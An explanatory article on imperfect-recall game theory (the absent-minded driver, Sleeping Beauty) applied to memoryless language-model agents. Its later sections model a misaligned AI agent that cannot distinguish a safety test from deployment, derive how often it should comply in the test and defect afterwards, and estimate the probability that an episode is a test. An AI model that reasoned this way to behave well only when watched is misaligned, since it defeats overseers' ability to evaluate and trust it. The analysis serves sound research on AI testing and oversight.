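# Imperfect recall models for memoryless language-model agents

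## What is imperfect recall, and in what sense does a language-model agent have it?

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if, at some point in a game, she no longer has information she once had, such as which card was played two rounds ago, which way she turned at the last junction, or even whether she has already had her turn. Most of game theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players forget nothing, and for decades mainly specialists studied the exceptions. Imperfect recall matters more now because of language models, the AI systems that write text or computer commands in response to text. A language model keeps no record of its past runs. In each new run, it has only its training and the text of the new request, so it may be unable to tell whether it has received the same request before, or whether the request comes from a customer or a tester.

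People who decide whether to release a model judge it largely by its behaviour in tests, but a model that could recognise a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. Game theory can describe exactly what a model can do when it has no way to recognise the test.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the notion of perfect recall in 1953. Interest in forgetful players revived when Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, argued that the usual interpretation of strategies needs care when a single player can forget. Their absent-minded driver, who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next, became the field's standard puzzle. A small group of researchers, often writing together, did most of the work of extending these ideas to AI. Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, set out a research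 agenda on how AI agents differ from the players that game theorists usually study. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analysed games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another. Emanuel Tewolde, working with several of these researchers, studied how hard it is to compute good play for a forgetful agent. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, asked what an overseer can gain by making an AI system unable to tell a test from the real task.

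### Game trees and information sets

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Play starts at the root and follows the branches until it reaches a leaf, where each player receives a payoff, a number measuring how good the outcome is for that player. At each point along the way, called a node, a player usually chooses the next branch. Some nodes are chance nodes, where the next branch is selected at random with fixed probabilities.

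In a game with one player, Ann, a dealer draws a card, which is red or black with equal probability, and lays it face down. Ann names a colour and wins a pound if she is right. The game tree starts at a chance node with two branches, each leading to a decision node for Ann. She cannot tell which of the two nodes she is at, so they form an information set, which is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart when she acts. The same actions must be available at every node in the set, since otherwise Ann could work out where she was from her options.

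A player's plan assigns actions to information sets rather than to the individual nodes inside them. Ann can therefore plan to say red, but not to say red only when the card is red. She can also plan to decide by a private coin toss. A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set, with a fresh draw at every visit.

The standard models idealise by assuming that Ann always knows the tree itself, including the chance probabilities and the payoffs, even though she may not know where she is in it.

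### From not knowing to forgetting

In the game just described, Ann never saw the card, so she lacks information but has forgotten nothing. Game theorists call this imperfect information. In a second version, the dealer shows Ann the card, she says "ready", and an hour later she has to name the colour but has forgotten it. She again faces two nodes that she cannot tell apart when she names the colour, but this time she could tell the earlier nodes apart when she said "ready".

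The formal definition gives each decision node a list of the information sets the player has passed through and the actions she took there, in order. A player has perfect recall if all nodes in the same information set have the same list. With the card face down, both lists are empty, so she has perfect recall. In the second version, she has imperfect recall because two nodes in the same information set have different lists, "saw red, said ready" and "saw black, said ready".

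A player can also forget her own actions. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forgetful penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle and picks again just before the kick, without remembering her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match.

Absentmindedness is a stronger form of imperfect recall in which two decision points on the *same* path of play lie in one information set. The penalty taker is not absentminded, since she knows whether the whistle has gone. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an agent who is. A coin lies heads up, and Bob has to decide whether to turn it over. If he leaves it alone, it looks the same the next time he sees it. He cannot remember whether he has already had his move, so he decides again. Fox and colleagues model the two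 decisions as independent draws from a single decision rule, so Bob cannot use one rule the first time he sees the coin and another the second time.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes throughout that players know how many actions have been played. It points out that this rules out absentmindedness, because two nodes on the same path always differ in that number. A player who knows this number can still forget everything else.

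### Why a forgetful player may need to toss a coin

Forgetting should be distinguished from mere ignorance because forgetting can change how a player should play. A single player with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomising. If Ann says red with probability *p*, her expected winnings are *p* times what red would earn her plus (1 − *p*) times what black would earn her. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two amounts. The same reasoning applies at each of her information sets in turn, however long the game.

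*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that puts a content recommender on many people's phones. The phones have no contact with the company during the day, but the company wants to use that time to learn which content people like. If the recommender follows a deterministic rule, every phone shows the same content and the company learns very little. It learns more if each phone picks content at random.

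Suppose two phones can each show item A or item B, and the company learns something worth 1 if they show different items and nothing if they show the same one. Any fixed rule makes both phones show the same item, so it earns 0. A rule that shows A with probability *p* on each phone independently earns 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The averaging argument fails because changing *p* changes what both phones do, so the payoff contains *p* multiplied by itself.

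Forgetting alone does not force a player to randomise. If the penalty taker faced an empty goal, she could plan to go left both times. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more exact on this point than the 2023 paper. It states that a single player without absentmindedness always has a best strategy that involves no randomness, whereas absentmindedness can force her to randomise, and it credits this result to a 1957 paper by Isbell. Without absentmindedness, each information set comes up at most once on any path, so no probability is multiplied by itself and the averaging argument still holds.

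The phone example depends on the phones being interchangeable. They can be listed along a single path, and because no phone has information about its position on the list, all of them fall into one information set. If each phone had a serial number, the company wouldn't need to randomize. Odd-numbered phones could show A and even-numbered phones B, and the company would get the full payoff of 1.

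When the penalty taker faces a goalkeeper, she has to be unpredictable. But if she draws a side at random at both decision points, the two draws disagree half the time and she spoils her own shot. She would rather toss one coin before the match and stick to the result throughout, which is a mixed strategy. Kuhn showed that under perfect recall a mixed strategy can achieve nothing that a behaviour strategy cannot, but under imperfect recall the two can achieve different outcomes. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their 2024 analysis on the grounds that sticking to one coin toss across several decisions already requires a form of memory. Similarly, separate runs of a language model could all follow one coin toss only if someone wrote its outcome into the text that each run receives.

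### The trained model as the player

Once training ends, a language model is a fixed rule that takes the text so far (the context) and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software draws one of these pieces, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call such models stateless, meaning that they store no record of prompts and outputs from one interaction to the next, and stochastic, meaning that the same query can yield different outputs. A chatbot seems to remember the previous message because the software sends that message again along with the new one.

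Most of this maps easily onto a game tree. The player is the trained model. A decision point is an episode, one run of the model from a fresh context to its end. The context's contents determine the information set, since the model receives no other information about its situation. The model's output is sampled afresh each time, so its output probabilities are a behaviour strategy in the strict sense. Chance or other players determine which requests arrive and who sends them.

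An agent may take many steps within one episode, such as writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. While the whole transcript stays in the context, the model has perfect recall within the episode and forgets only between episodes, so treating everything it does in an episode as one action is a reasonable simplification.

Payoffs are the hardest part to translate, because nobody can tell what a language model wants, or whether "wants" is the right word. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) take the usual approach in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. Their analysis requires only that the system behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, whatever the mechanism, so it needs no claim about consciousness or real desires.

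Suppose a company wants to check a coding model before release. On Monday a tester asks it for the login page of a web shop, along with some instructions. The answer is fine and the company releases the model. On Friday a customer sends the same request and instructions, word for word. An outside observer sees an important difference, since a flaw on Monday does no harm and a flaw on Friday may let a thief in. But the model receives identical text on both days, and a fixed rule applied to identical text gives identical probabilities. Monday and Friday therefore belong to one information set. Because Monday comes before Friday on the same path of play, this is absentmindedness, and the model is in Bob's position with the coin. Kovařík and colleagues likewise treat the claim that the AI cannot distinguish testing from deployment as equivalent to the claim that the deployed copy cannot recall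 having already passed the test.

The two answers may still differ by chance. Suppose the model writes a security hole into one login page in a hundred. Then the chance of a sound page on Monday followed by a flawed one on Friday is 0.99 × 0.01, or just under 1%. But the model cannot follow the rule "write sound code for the tester and flawed code for the customer", just as Ann could not follow the rule "say red when the card is red".

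Absentmindedness requires the requests to match word for word. If the software stamps each request with the date, the date distinguishes requests made on different days, and strictly speaking the absentmindedness is gone. The model may still be unable to determine whether a Monday in March is a day for tests. That uncertainty is ordinary imperfect recall if the model receives requests on both Monday and Friday, since it has no memory of Monday's test when Friday comes. If it only ever receives one request, the uncertainty is plain imperfect information. A date or a small difference in wording matters in practice only if the model's behaviour responds to it, and Perrier and Bennett stress that small changes of wording can shift a model's output considerably.

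### Where the forgetting comes from

Game solvers were an early example of programs that forget by design, even though computers have plenty of memory. Programs that beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker used a simplified version of the game that dropped unimportant details of the past to leave room for more detail about the present. This forgetting was a computational shortcut, and the real game had perfect recall. In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues name four other sources of forgetting, all of which are part of the agent's actual situation.

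One reason for imperfect recall is deliberate deletion, usually to protect privacy. Their example is a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it is not allowed to keep any information about that person. The 2026 paper adds a medical system that looks for blood donors and must erase what it learns about people who turn out to be unsuitable donors. In Tewolde and colleagues' test problem based on this system, the agent even forgets that it picked an unsuitable candidate, so it may waste a turn picking the same one again.

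Imperfect recall can also come from distribution. A system that runs on many machines may act on one of them without access to what it knew when it acted on another, even though that information still exists elsewhere.

Different users may also start instances of the same program for their own purposes, and no instance has access to what the others observe. Finally, someone may simulate the agent, for example to find out whether it will later act in a trustworthy way. The instance that eventually acts in the real world has no access to what happened in the simulation.

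A language model fits the last two descriptions without any special design. Thousands of people run the same model at once, and its developer has run it on tests before any of them. Chen and colleagues treat forgetting as something that an overseer imposes, but with a bare language model much of it happens without the overseer doing anything. The overseer's harder job is to keep clues out of the context. The theory suits machines better than people in one respect. Tewolde and colleagues remarked in 2024 that human forgetting is patchy and hard to predict, whereas an AI system's forgetting follows rules that its designers can write down.

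### Many copies as one agent

The two runs in the login-page example happened one after the other, but copies of a model often run side by side. Imperfect recall describes this case too, although it may seem strained to say that one copy has "forgotten" what another is doing at the same moment. Suppose two copies each receive a request at noon. A tree has to put one decision above the other, so we put copy 1 first. Copy 2 does not see what copy 1 did, so its decision nodes after each of copy 1's possible actions all lie in one information set. Putting copy 2 first would change nothing of substance, because neither copy sees the other and the payoff depends only on the pair of actions. The tree is the same as for a single agent that acts, loses all memory of doing so, and acts again. If the two requests are identical, all the nodes merge into one information set and the agent is absentminded.

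Game theorists have long modeled a team as a single player with imperfect recall. Bridge partners, for example, share a goal but cannot talk freely, so one can model them as a single player who forgets one hand while playing the other.

For copies of a language model the move rests on two assumptions. The copies must share a policy, which they do if they run on the same trained model with the same sampling settings. Different instructions from different operators do no harm here, since instructions are part of the context and only place the copies in different information sets. A version with further training is another matter: it follows a different rule, and strictly speaking it is a different player. (Memory tools and messages between copies blur the picture from the other side, by giving one copy access to what another did.)

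The copies must also share a goal, which is a more demanding condition. A single player gets one payoff at each leaf, for the whole path. In the evaluation game of Kovařík and colleagues, a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with the evaluator's) gets no payoff from the test itself but gets one from taking its preferred action once deployed. If the AI behaves well in the test for the sake of that later payoff, the copy under test is giving something up so that a deployed copy can take the action. That makes sense only if the copy under test cares about the whole path rather than just its own episode. Copies that each care only about their own episode would be several players who happen to follow the same rule, and the single-player tree would misdescribe them.

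Identically trained copies of a model share a policy, but they can still have different goals. Each copy may have the goal "Get a high score in this episode", but "this episode" refers to a different episode for each one. Perrier and Bennett go further and doubt that language-model agents have coherent goals at all, because a change of wording redirects them so easily. Their doubt does not affect the claim that the forgetful player has a single policy, since a model can follow one fixed rule and still behave, from one prompt to the next, in ways that no single goal would explain.

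## What should an agent do when it cannot tell its decision points apart?

Piccione and Rubinstein invented the story of a man who sits in a bar planning his drive home. He has to take the motorway and leave it at the second exit. Getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous part of town, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. He also cannot use a note or counter to keep track.

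The driver's problem is about the smallest possible case of absentmindedness, with two decision points on one path, both in the same information set. The best plan he can make at the bar takes a few lines of algebra to find, and nobody disputes it. The disagreement is over what he should do when he reaches an exit and reconsiders.

### The plan made in the bar

Suppose first that he can only follow a fixed rule. If he always leaves, he takes the first exit and gets a payoff of 0. If he always drives on, he reaches the motel and gets a payoff of 1. Always driving on is therefore the better rule, but neither rule gets him home, because he would have to drive on at the first exit and leave at the second, and he can't tell them apart.

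Now let him randomise. At each exit he continues with probability *p*, with a fresh draw each time. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p* and gets 0. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

A fair coin (*p* = 1/2) gives him 1.25, more than either fixed rule. The payoff's slope, 4 − 6*p*, is positive below *p* = 2/3 and negative above it, so the payoff peaks at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Setting *p* = 2/3 is therefore the ex ante optimal policy, the best one judged before play begins. Over 900 nights with this policy, he would end up in the bad part of town about 300 times, at home 200 times and in the motel 400 times.

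A single coin tossed in the bar and obeyed all night would not do, since it would only mix the payoffs 0 and 1.

### The plan reviewed at the exit

If a player with perfect recall starts with the best plan, the rest of that plan is still best at every point he reaches. Engineers know a version of this as Bellman's principle. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that it can fail when memory is limited, and Piccione and Rubinstein found that it fails for the driver.

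They begin with fixed rules, such as a plan to drive on at both exits. A driver with this plan passes both exits every night, so when he reaches one, he reasons that it is equally likely to be either. Leaving gives 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of 2, while driving on to the motel gives only 1, so he wants to leave. But if his rule is to leave at exits, he would never have got past the first, so he must be there now, where leaving gives 0. He should therefore drive on, which returns him to his original plan, and the same reasoning starts again.

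Randomising removes the circle but leaves the conflict in place. Take the plan *p* = 2/3 and the 900 nights. The driver reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times, so 900 of his 1,500 visits, or 3/5, are to the first. He therefore gives probability 3/5 to being there. (This is the belief rule called thirding. Its rival, double halving, gives 2/3 here, and the conflict survives with slightly different numbers.)

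Next he asks which *p* would be best from now on. If he is at the first exit, the whole trip is still ahead of him and is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, he gets 4 by leaving and 1 by driving on, which averages 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

3/5(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5(4 − 3*p*) = 8/5 + 6/5 *p* − 9/5 *p*².

This peaks at *p* = 1/3. He calculates that keeping to the plan is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8. But if he uses 1/3 at every exit, his average payoff is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as if he always went to the motel.

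Revising again doesn't solve the driver's problem. If his current policy is *q*, he assigns probability 1/(1 + *q*) to being at the first exit, and the same calculation gives a new policy of 2/3 − *q*/2. Starting from 2/3, he moves to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12. The only policy the calculation leaves unchanged is *q* = 4/9, which means leaving with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent strategy, meaning that he would never want to replace it along the way. Its expected payoff is 32/27, about 1.19, which is less than he would get by flipping a fair coin at each exit.

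People usually change their plans because their tastes have changed or they have learned something. Neither reason applies to the driver, whose tastes are constant and who knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles of rationality, one requiring him to keep to a plan unless his information or preferences change, and the other requiring him to maximise his expected payoff at every moment, given what he then believes.

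His beliefs do change, however. In the bar he gave probability 1/3 to ending up in the bad part of town. At an exit, with the plan unchanged, he gives it only 1/5, because the 300 nights that end there account for 300 of the 1,500 visits. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, argue that absentmindedness can shift probabilities even when no new information arrives. The shift also changes what the trip seems worth to him. Grove and Halpern pointed out, in the same round of papers, that the driver would accept 4/3 in the bar as a fair price for calling off the trip but refuse the same offer at the first exit he came to, because the trip would then seem worth 1.6.

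### What the driver assumes he controls

The conflict comes from assuming that the driver, at an exit, can reset his policy for both that exit and any later one without changing what he did earlier. The shift in belief alone does not make him change his plan.

The formula reflects both halves of the premise. The first term contains *p*² because the new policy also governs the second exit, while the weights 3/5 and 2/5 come from the old policy. In using these weights, the driver assumes that he gets past the first exit two times in three. But if this reasoning persuades him now, it would also have persuaded him at the first exit, and he would have got past it only one time in three. With *p* = 1/3 throughout, he would reach the second exit on 300 of 900 nights, not the 600 he assumes.

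His calculation would be right if, on one visit picked at random from the 1,500, someone offered him a one-off chance to change his policy for the rest of that night. Earlier visits would then have followed the old plan, and 1/3 would be the best choice, but a driver does not ordinarily get such an offer.

Making the weights depend on the policy, so that the probability of being at the first exit becomes 1/(1 + *p*), does not fix the calculation. A commenter tried this under Wei Dai's post *the absent minded driver*, on the forum LessWrong, and got (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which peaks at about *p* = 0.53. This third answer is still wrong because, as the commenter noted, the sum counts the payoff twice on a night when the driver visits both exits, although he receives it only once. The expression is twice the ex ante payoff divided by the average number of exits he reaches per night, so it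 favours policies that cut the trip short.

### One visit at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any paradox. They call the example provocative and worth having, but they reject the premise that the driver, when he is at one exit, also controls what he does at the other. They argue that he knows the same reasoning will occur at both exits, but his present decision determines only what he does at the current one. He can coordinate the two decisions only in advance, in the bar.

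So let *q* be the probability with which he continues at the other exit, and treat it as given. He is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + *q*) and at the second with probability *q*/(1 + *q*). If he is at the first, leaving pays 0, while continuing brings him to the second exit and pays 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. If he is at the second, continuing pays 1 and leaving pays 4, so continuing loses him 3. Altogether, continuing instead of leaving gains him

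[(4 − 3*q*) − 3*q*]/(1 + *q*) = (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*).

If *q* is below 2/3, the gain is positive and he should continue for certain. If *q* is above 2/3, he should leave for certain. Both results contradict the assumption that he continues with probability *q*. He is indifferent only at *q* = 2/3, where both actions are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the policy he chose in the bar.

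This is causal decision theory (CDT), in which an action is judged by what would change if the present decision differed and all others stayed fixed. A policy is a CDT equilibrium if no deviation at a single visit would improve it. Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this idea in their original paper as a "modified multiself" approach, in which each visit belongs to a separate self, and they thanked Aumann for discussions of it. They proved that in any single-player problem, every ex ante optimal policy is a CDT equilibrium if the player counts visits as the driver did to reach 3/5.

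In the driver's example, 4 − 6*q* is also the slope of the ex ante payoff. In general, as Tewolde and colleagues set out in 2023, the slope in the direction of an action equals the value of taking that action on one visit, multiplied by the expected number of visits. A tiny increase in the probability of continuing applies at both exits, but the chance that it changes the driver's action at both on the same night is negligible, so its effect is the sum of two separate one-visit effects. The slope is zero where the ex ante payoff is highest, so no one-visit deviation from that point gains anything.

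A policy can pass the test and still be bad. Suppose the driver's home were at the end of the motorway and both exits were worthless. A driver who always exits would gain nothing by continuing once, since he would leave at the next exit. His policy is therefore a CDT equilibrium that earns nothing, even though he could get home by staying on the road. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2024 that there is no upper limit on how far such an equilibrium can fall short of the best policy.

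Without random draws, the original driver has the opposite problem, as Wei Dai notes, because neither fixed rule passes. If he always drives on, he would rather leave this once, and if he always leaves, he would rather drive on this once. Driving on is still the best fixed rule, but he cannot justify it by reasoning about one visit at a time. This would matter for a language model that always chose the most probable next token, since it could follow only fixed rules.

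### Gilboa, Halpern and the reply

Others kept the recommendation to continue with probability 2/3 but argued for it differently. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that an information set should never contain two points on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first, each taking the other's behaviour as given. If one continues with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, each has an expected payoff of 2*p* + 2*q* − 3*pq*. Each is indifferent when the other continues with probability 2/3, so the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is the driver's optimal policy.

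Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the other papers, object that Gilboa has removed the puzzle by changing the problem. The two-agent game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. The agent who leaves is equally likely to act first, in which case they get 0, or second, in which case they get 4, so they average 2. Two agents can achieve this average because they differ from each other, but no absentminded driver can. The objection has force if one takes the two-agent game literally, but identical copies of a language model with identical inputs could not play this equilibrium either.

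Gilboa's position still has support. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) distinguishes the phenomenon of absentmindedness from the model that lets one path cross an information set twice, and holds that one can accept the driver's story and keep a theory of games that forbids such crossings.

In *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), Halpern proposed that a player who reconsiders his plan should assume he is doing so for the first time. The driver then assumes he is at the first exit with the whole trip ahead, so his best policy is the one he chose in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to make sense of. A driver who wants to change his plan might infer that this is his first chance, because he would have changed it at any earlier one. But they asked why a driver who reviews his plan and confirms it should rule out being at the second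 exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to Aumann and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They accept that the driver *may* control only his present action, but deny that this is the only way to understand the situation. Aumann and colleagues had said that it would take a "mysterious psychic process" for a decision at one exit to control the decision at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what process leads a man to treat his present choice as having no bearing on what he will do later, when he knows that he will face identical circumstances.

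They also offer a variant in which the driver can physically control what happens at later exits. At every exit, a program calculates the rational policy. The driver can then type Y to carry out the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with a stated probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the program returns a 2/3 probability of continuing, the replacement would continue with probability 1/3, and the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier exit. By the calculation above, N is worth 1.8 to him and Y only 1.6. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only policy for which Y is never worse than N, whatever probability the replacement uses.

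This is a good answer to the charge that they had never produced an explicit paradoxical scenario, but it doesn't show that the driver should type N. N looks better only while he believes that he typed Y before. A driver disposed to type N whenever the program offers 1/3 will type it at the first exit too, and he will average 1.

### What remains in dispute

Hardly anyone in the debate tells the driver to use 1/3. Battigalli, who lets a player revise his future actions only in situations the original plan would never have led to, also ends at 2/3. However, Piccione and Rubinstein report that Binmore and Lipman each argued that a policy other than the ex ante optimum is reasonable. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves wrote in their first paper that committing to the ex ante optimal policy is obviously the right norm, but they had no firm view on why the driver's reasoning at the exit goes wrong.

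One explanation they considered is that expected payoffs are the wrong basis for a decision at an exit. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, a person weighs actions against possible states of the world, and those states must not depend on the action. "I am at the second exit" does depend on it, because it is true only if the driver continued at the first. Some commenters under Wei Dai's post reached a similar view and concluded that the probability of being at the first exit should not affect the decision.

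Wei Dai asks why the driver needs any theory of what to do at the exit, when he could remember the best plan, or work it out again, and follow it. Updateless decision theory, a proposal popular on that forum, amounts to this in the driver's case. It is simple, gives the right answer, and still works when only fixed rules are available. It does not explain what the driver should believe about where he is, or how that belief bears on what he does.

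Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the driver still calculates at the exit, but judges an action on the assumption that he makes the same choice at every indistinguishable decision point, including past ones. Yudkowsky notes in his entry *absentminded driver* that only the driver's poor memory links the two choices, whereas other puzzles about linked decisions usually involve an outsider who predicts what the agent will do. EDT gives 2/3 when the belief rule is double halving and the commenter's 0.53 when it is thirding.

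In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues still described it as controversial whether a player considering a deviation should assume that it happens once or that it recurs throughout the information set. Newer applied work often assumes that it happens once. For example, *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) models a player who answers offers without knowing how many rounds have passed, and bases its equilibrium on the argument of Aumann and colleagues.

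The agreement on 2/3 also depends on the driver being unable to tell, at either exit, which one he has reached. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who would recognise the first exit but at the second cannot tell which one he is at. The sets of exits he considers possible at each point partly overlap, so standard information sets cannot describe him. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, studied such variants and constructed one in which the plan that is best in advance fails the one-visit test.

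### The driver as an agent under test

The driver's problem becomes a testing game with one test if the driver is a misaligned AI agent, the first exit is a safety test and the second is deployment. The agent cannot tell the test from deployment. Continuing corresponds to complying, which is acting as the overseer wishes, and leaving corresponds to defecting, which is taking the action the agent prefers. If the agent defects in the test, the overseer catches it and never deploys it, so it gets 0. It gets 4 if it complies in the test and defects once deployed, and 1 if it complies throughout.

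An agent that could recognise the test would comply in it, defect afterwards every time, and receive a payoff of 4. The forgetful agent does best by complying with probability 2/3 at each decision point. It then fails the test with probability 1/3, passes and later defects with probability 2/9, and complies throughout with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff is 4/3 instead of 4, and its chance of doing harm in deployment is 22% instead of 100%.

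Two effects produce that fall. The first is screening, in which the test keeps some misaligned agents out of deployment. The second is disciplining, in which the agent complies more often because its current decision may be a test. *Friend or Foe* (2025) uses the same two terms to explain how, in Chen and colleagues' model, an overseer with enough tests can do as well as if it faced no misalignment problem.

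How often a single test makes the agent comply depends on the agent's payoffs. Let *D* be the value of defecting undetected, *C* the value of complying throughout, and *p* the probability that the agent complies at each decision point. Its expected payoff is *Dp*(1 − *p*) + *Cp*². If *D* is more than twice *C*, the best *p* is *D*/(2(*D* − *C*)), which is 2/3 when *D* = 4 and *C* = 1. If complying is worth nothing to the agent, it complies half the time, however large *D* is. If *D* is at most twice *C*, it always complies, so the overseer deploys a misaligned agent that never defects.

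The dispute about the driver has a practical side here, because a misaligned agent's behaviour depends on how it reasons.

| How the agent settles on its policy | Probability of complying | Fails the test | Passes, then defects | Complies throughout | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in advance and keeps to the plan | 2/3 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 1.33 |
| Assumes control over later decisions, and revises until nothing changes | 4/9 | 56% | 25% | 20% | 1.19 |
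| Makes the same assumption, and revises the best plan once | 1/3 | 67% | 22% | 11% | 1.00 |

A misaligned agent's overall chance of passing the test and then doing harm is about the same whether it plans well or revises its plan once. Among the agents that pass, however, one in three defects if they plan well, and two in three if they revise once. The agents that reason worst fail the test most often, but they are also the most dangerous to deploy if they pass.

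The motorway story does not treat the overseer as a player. Its road never changes, which corresponds to an overseer that always runs exactly one test, always deploys an agent that passes and never deploys one that fails. If the overseer sometimes skipped the test, any given request would be more likely to be real, and the agent would have more reason to defect.

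## How likely should a forgetful agent think it is that it is being tested?

An agent that might be in a test has to estimate whether the overseer has already deployed it, just as a driver at an exit has to estimate whether he has already passed one. If the driver continues with probability 2/3, one belief rule puts the chance that he is at the second exit at 2/5, and another puts it at 1/3. The two rules come from opposite sides of a long philosophical dispute over the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

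### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep. They flip a fair coin to decide how often to wake her. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking feels the same to her. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

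Adam Elga, who made the puzzle well known in 2000, answered that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads and tails equal probability, because the researchers could toss the coin after Monday's waking without changing the experiment. So the three possible wakings are equally likely, and the coin landed heads in only one. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. He argued that Beauty learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. He gave 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each tails waking.

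Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, describes a difficulty with Lewis's version. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, the usual way of updating rules out Tuesday and raises her probability of heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Draper and Pust showed that a bookmaker could exploit the rise from 1/2 on Sunday to 2/3 on Monday to guarantee that she loses money. Halpern and Meacham avoid the problem by keeping her probability of heads at 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns the day, so this position is called double halving.

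A company could put a language model in the same position by tossing a coin to decide whether to test it before release. On heads the model goes straight to a customer, and on tails it is tested first and then goes to the customer, with the same request every time. If the model always passes the test, the probability that the present episode is the test is 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under double halving. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, get the same two figures for an agent facing a predictor who simulates it only if a coin lands tails.

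### The probability of being deployed

Tewolde and colleagues gave both rules in general form in 2023, following Piccione and Rubinstein. Let *r*(*h*) be the probability that play reaches decision point *h*. Thirding gives

P(at *h*) = *r*(*h*) / *V*,

where *V* is the sum of *r* over all points in the information set, which is also the number of visits to expect per game.

Double halving starts from whole histories, meaning complete paths from the root to a leaf. It drops the histories that never visit the information set and divides the probabilities of the rest by *R*, the probability of visiting the set at all. It then splits each history's share evenly among its visits. If *n*(*z*) is the number of visits in history *z*, the result is

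P(at *h*) = (1/*R*) × the sum of P(*z*)/*n*(*z*) over all histories *z* that pass through *h*.

The agent that faces one test and complies with probability 2/3 always reaches the test and reaches deployment two times in three, so *V* = 5/3, and thirding gives deployment a probability of (2/3)/(5/3) = 2/5. For double halving, *R* = 1. The histories in which the agent passes the test have a total probability of 2/3 and contain two visits each, so deployment gets half of 2/3, or 1/3. If the agent complies with probability *p*, thirding gives *p*/(1 + *p*) and double halving gives *p*/2.

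Each number is the right answer to a different question about frequencies. Suppose 900 such agents go through the procedure and leave 900 test transcripts and 600 deployment transcripts. An auditor who draws one transcript at random from the whole pool gets a deployment transcript 40% of the time. If she first picks an agent at random and then one of that agent's transcripts, she gets a deployment transcript 33% of the time.

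The rules disagree only when some histories contain more visits than others. If the overseer always runs nine tests and deploys the agent only if it complies in all of them, every history has nine or ten visits, so the rules nearly agree. For an agent that complies 90% of the time, the probability of being in deployment is 4.1% by thirding and 3.9% by double halving. The gap is much larger if the overseer runs one test and an agent that passes then answers 99 identical customer requests. If the agent complies with probability 2/3, there are on average 66 deployment episodes for each test, so thirding gives deployment a probability of 66/67, or 98.5%. Double halving gives 2/3 × 99/100, or 66%. The double-halving figure cannot exceed 2/3 however long deployment lasts, because a third of agents fail the test.

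### From a belief to a decision

To choose an action based on this probability, the agent needs a way to evaluate actions. Under CDT, it holds its choices in all other episodes fixed, while under EDT, it assumes that it makes the same choice in every episode it cannot distinguish from this one. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a deviation considered under CDT may not match any policy the agent could have picked in advance, since it treats one episode differently from another that looks the same.

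For the agent with one test, this gives four combinations. Its payoffs are the same as the driver's (4, 1 and 0), so the best policy it can choose in advance is again to comply with probability 2/3.

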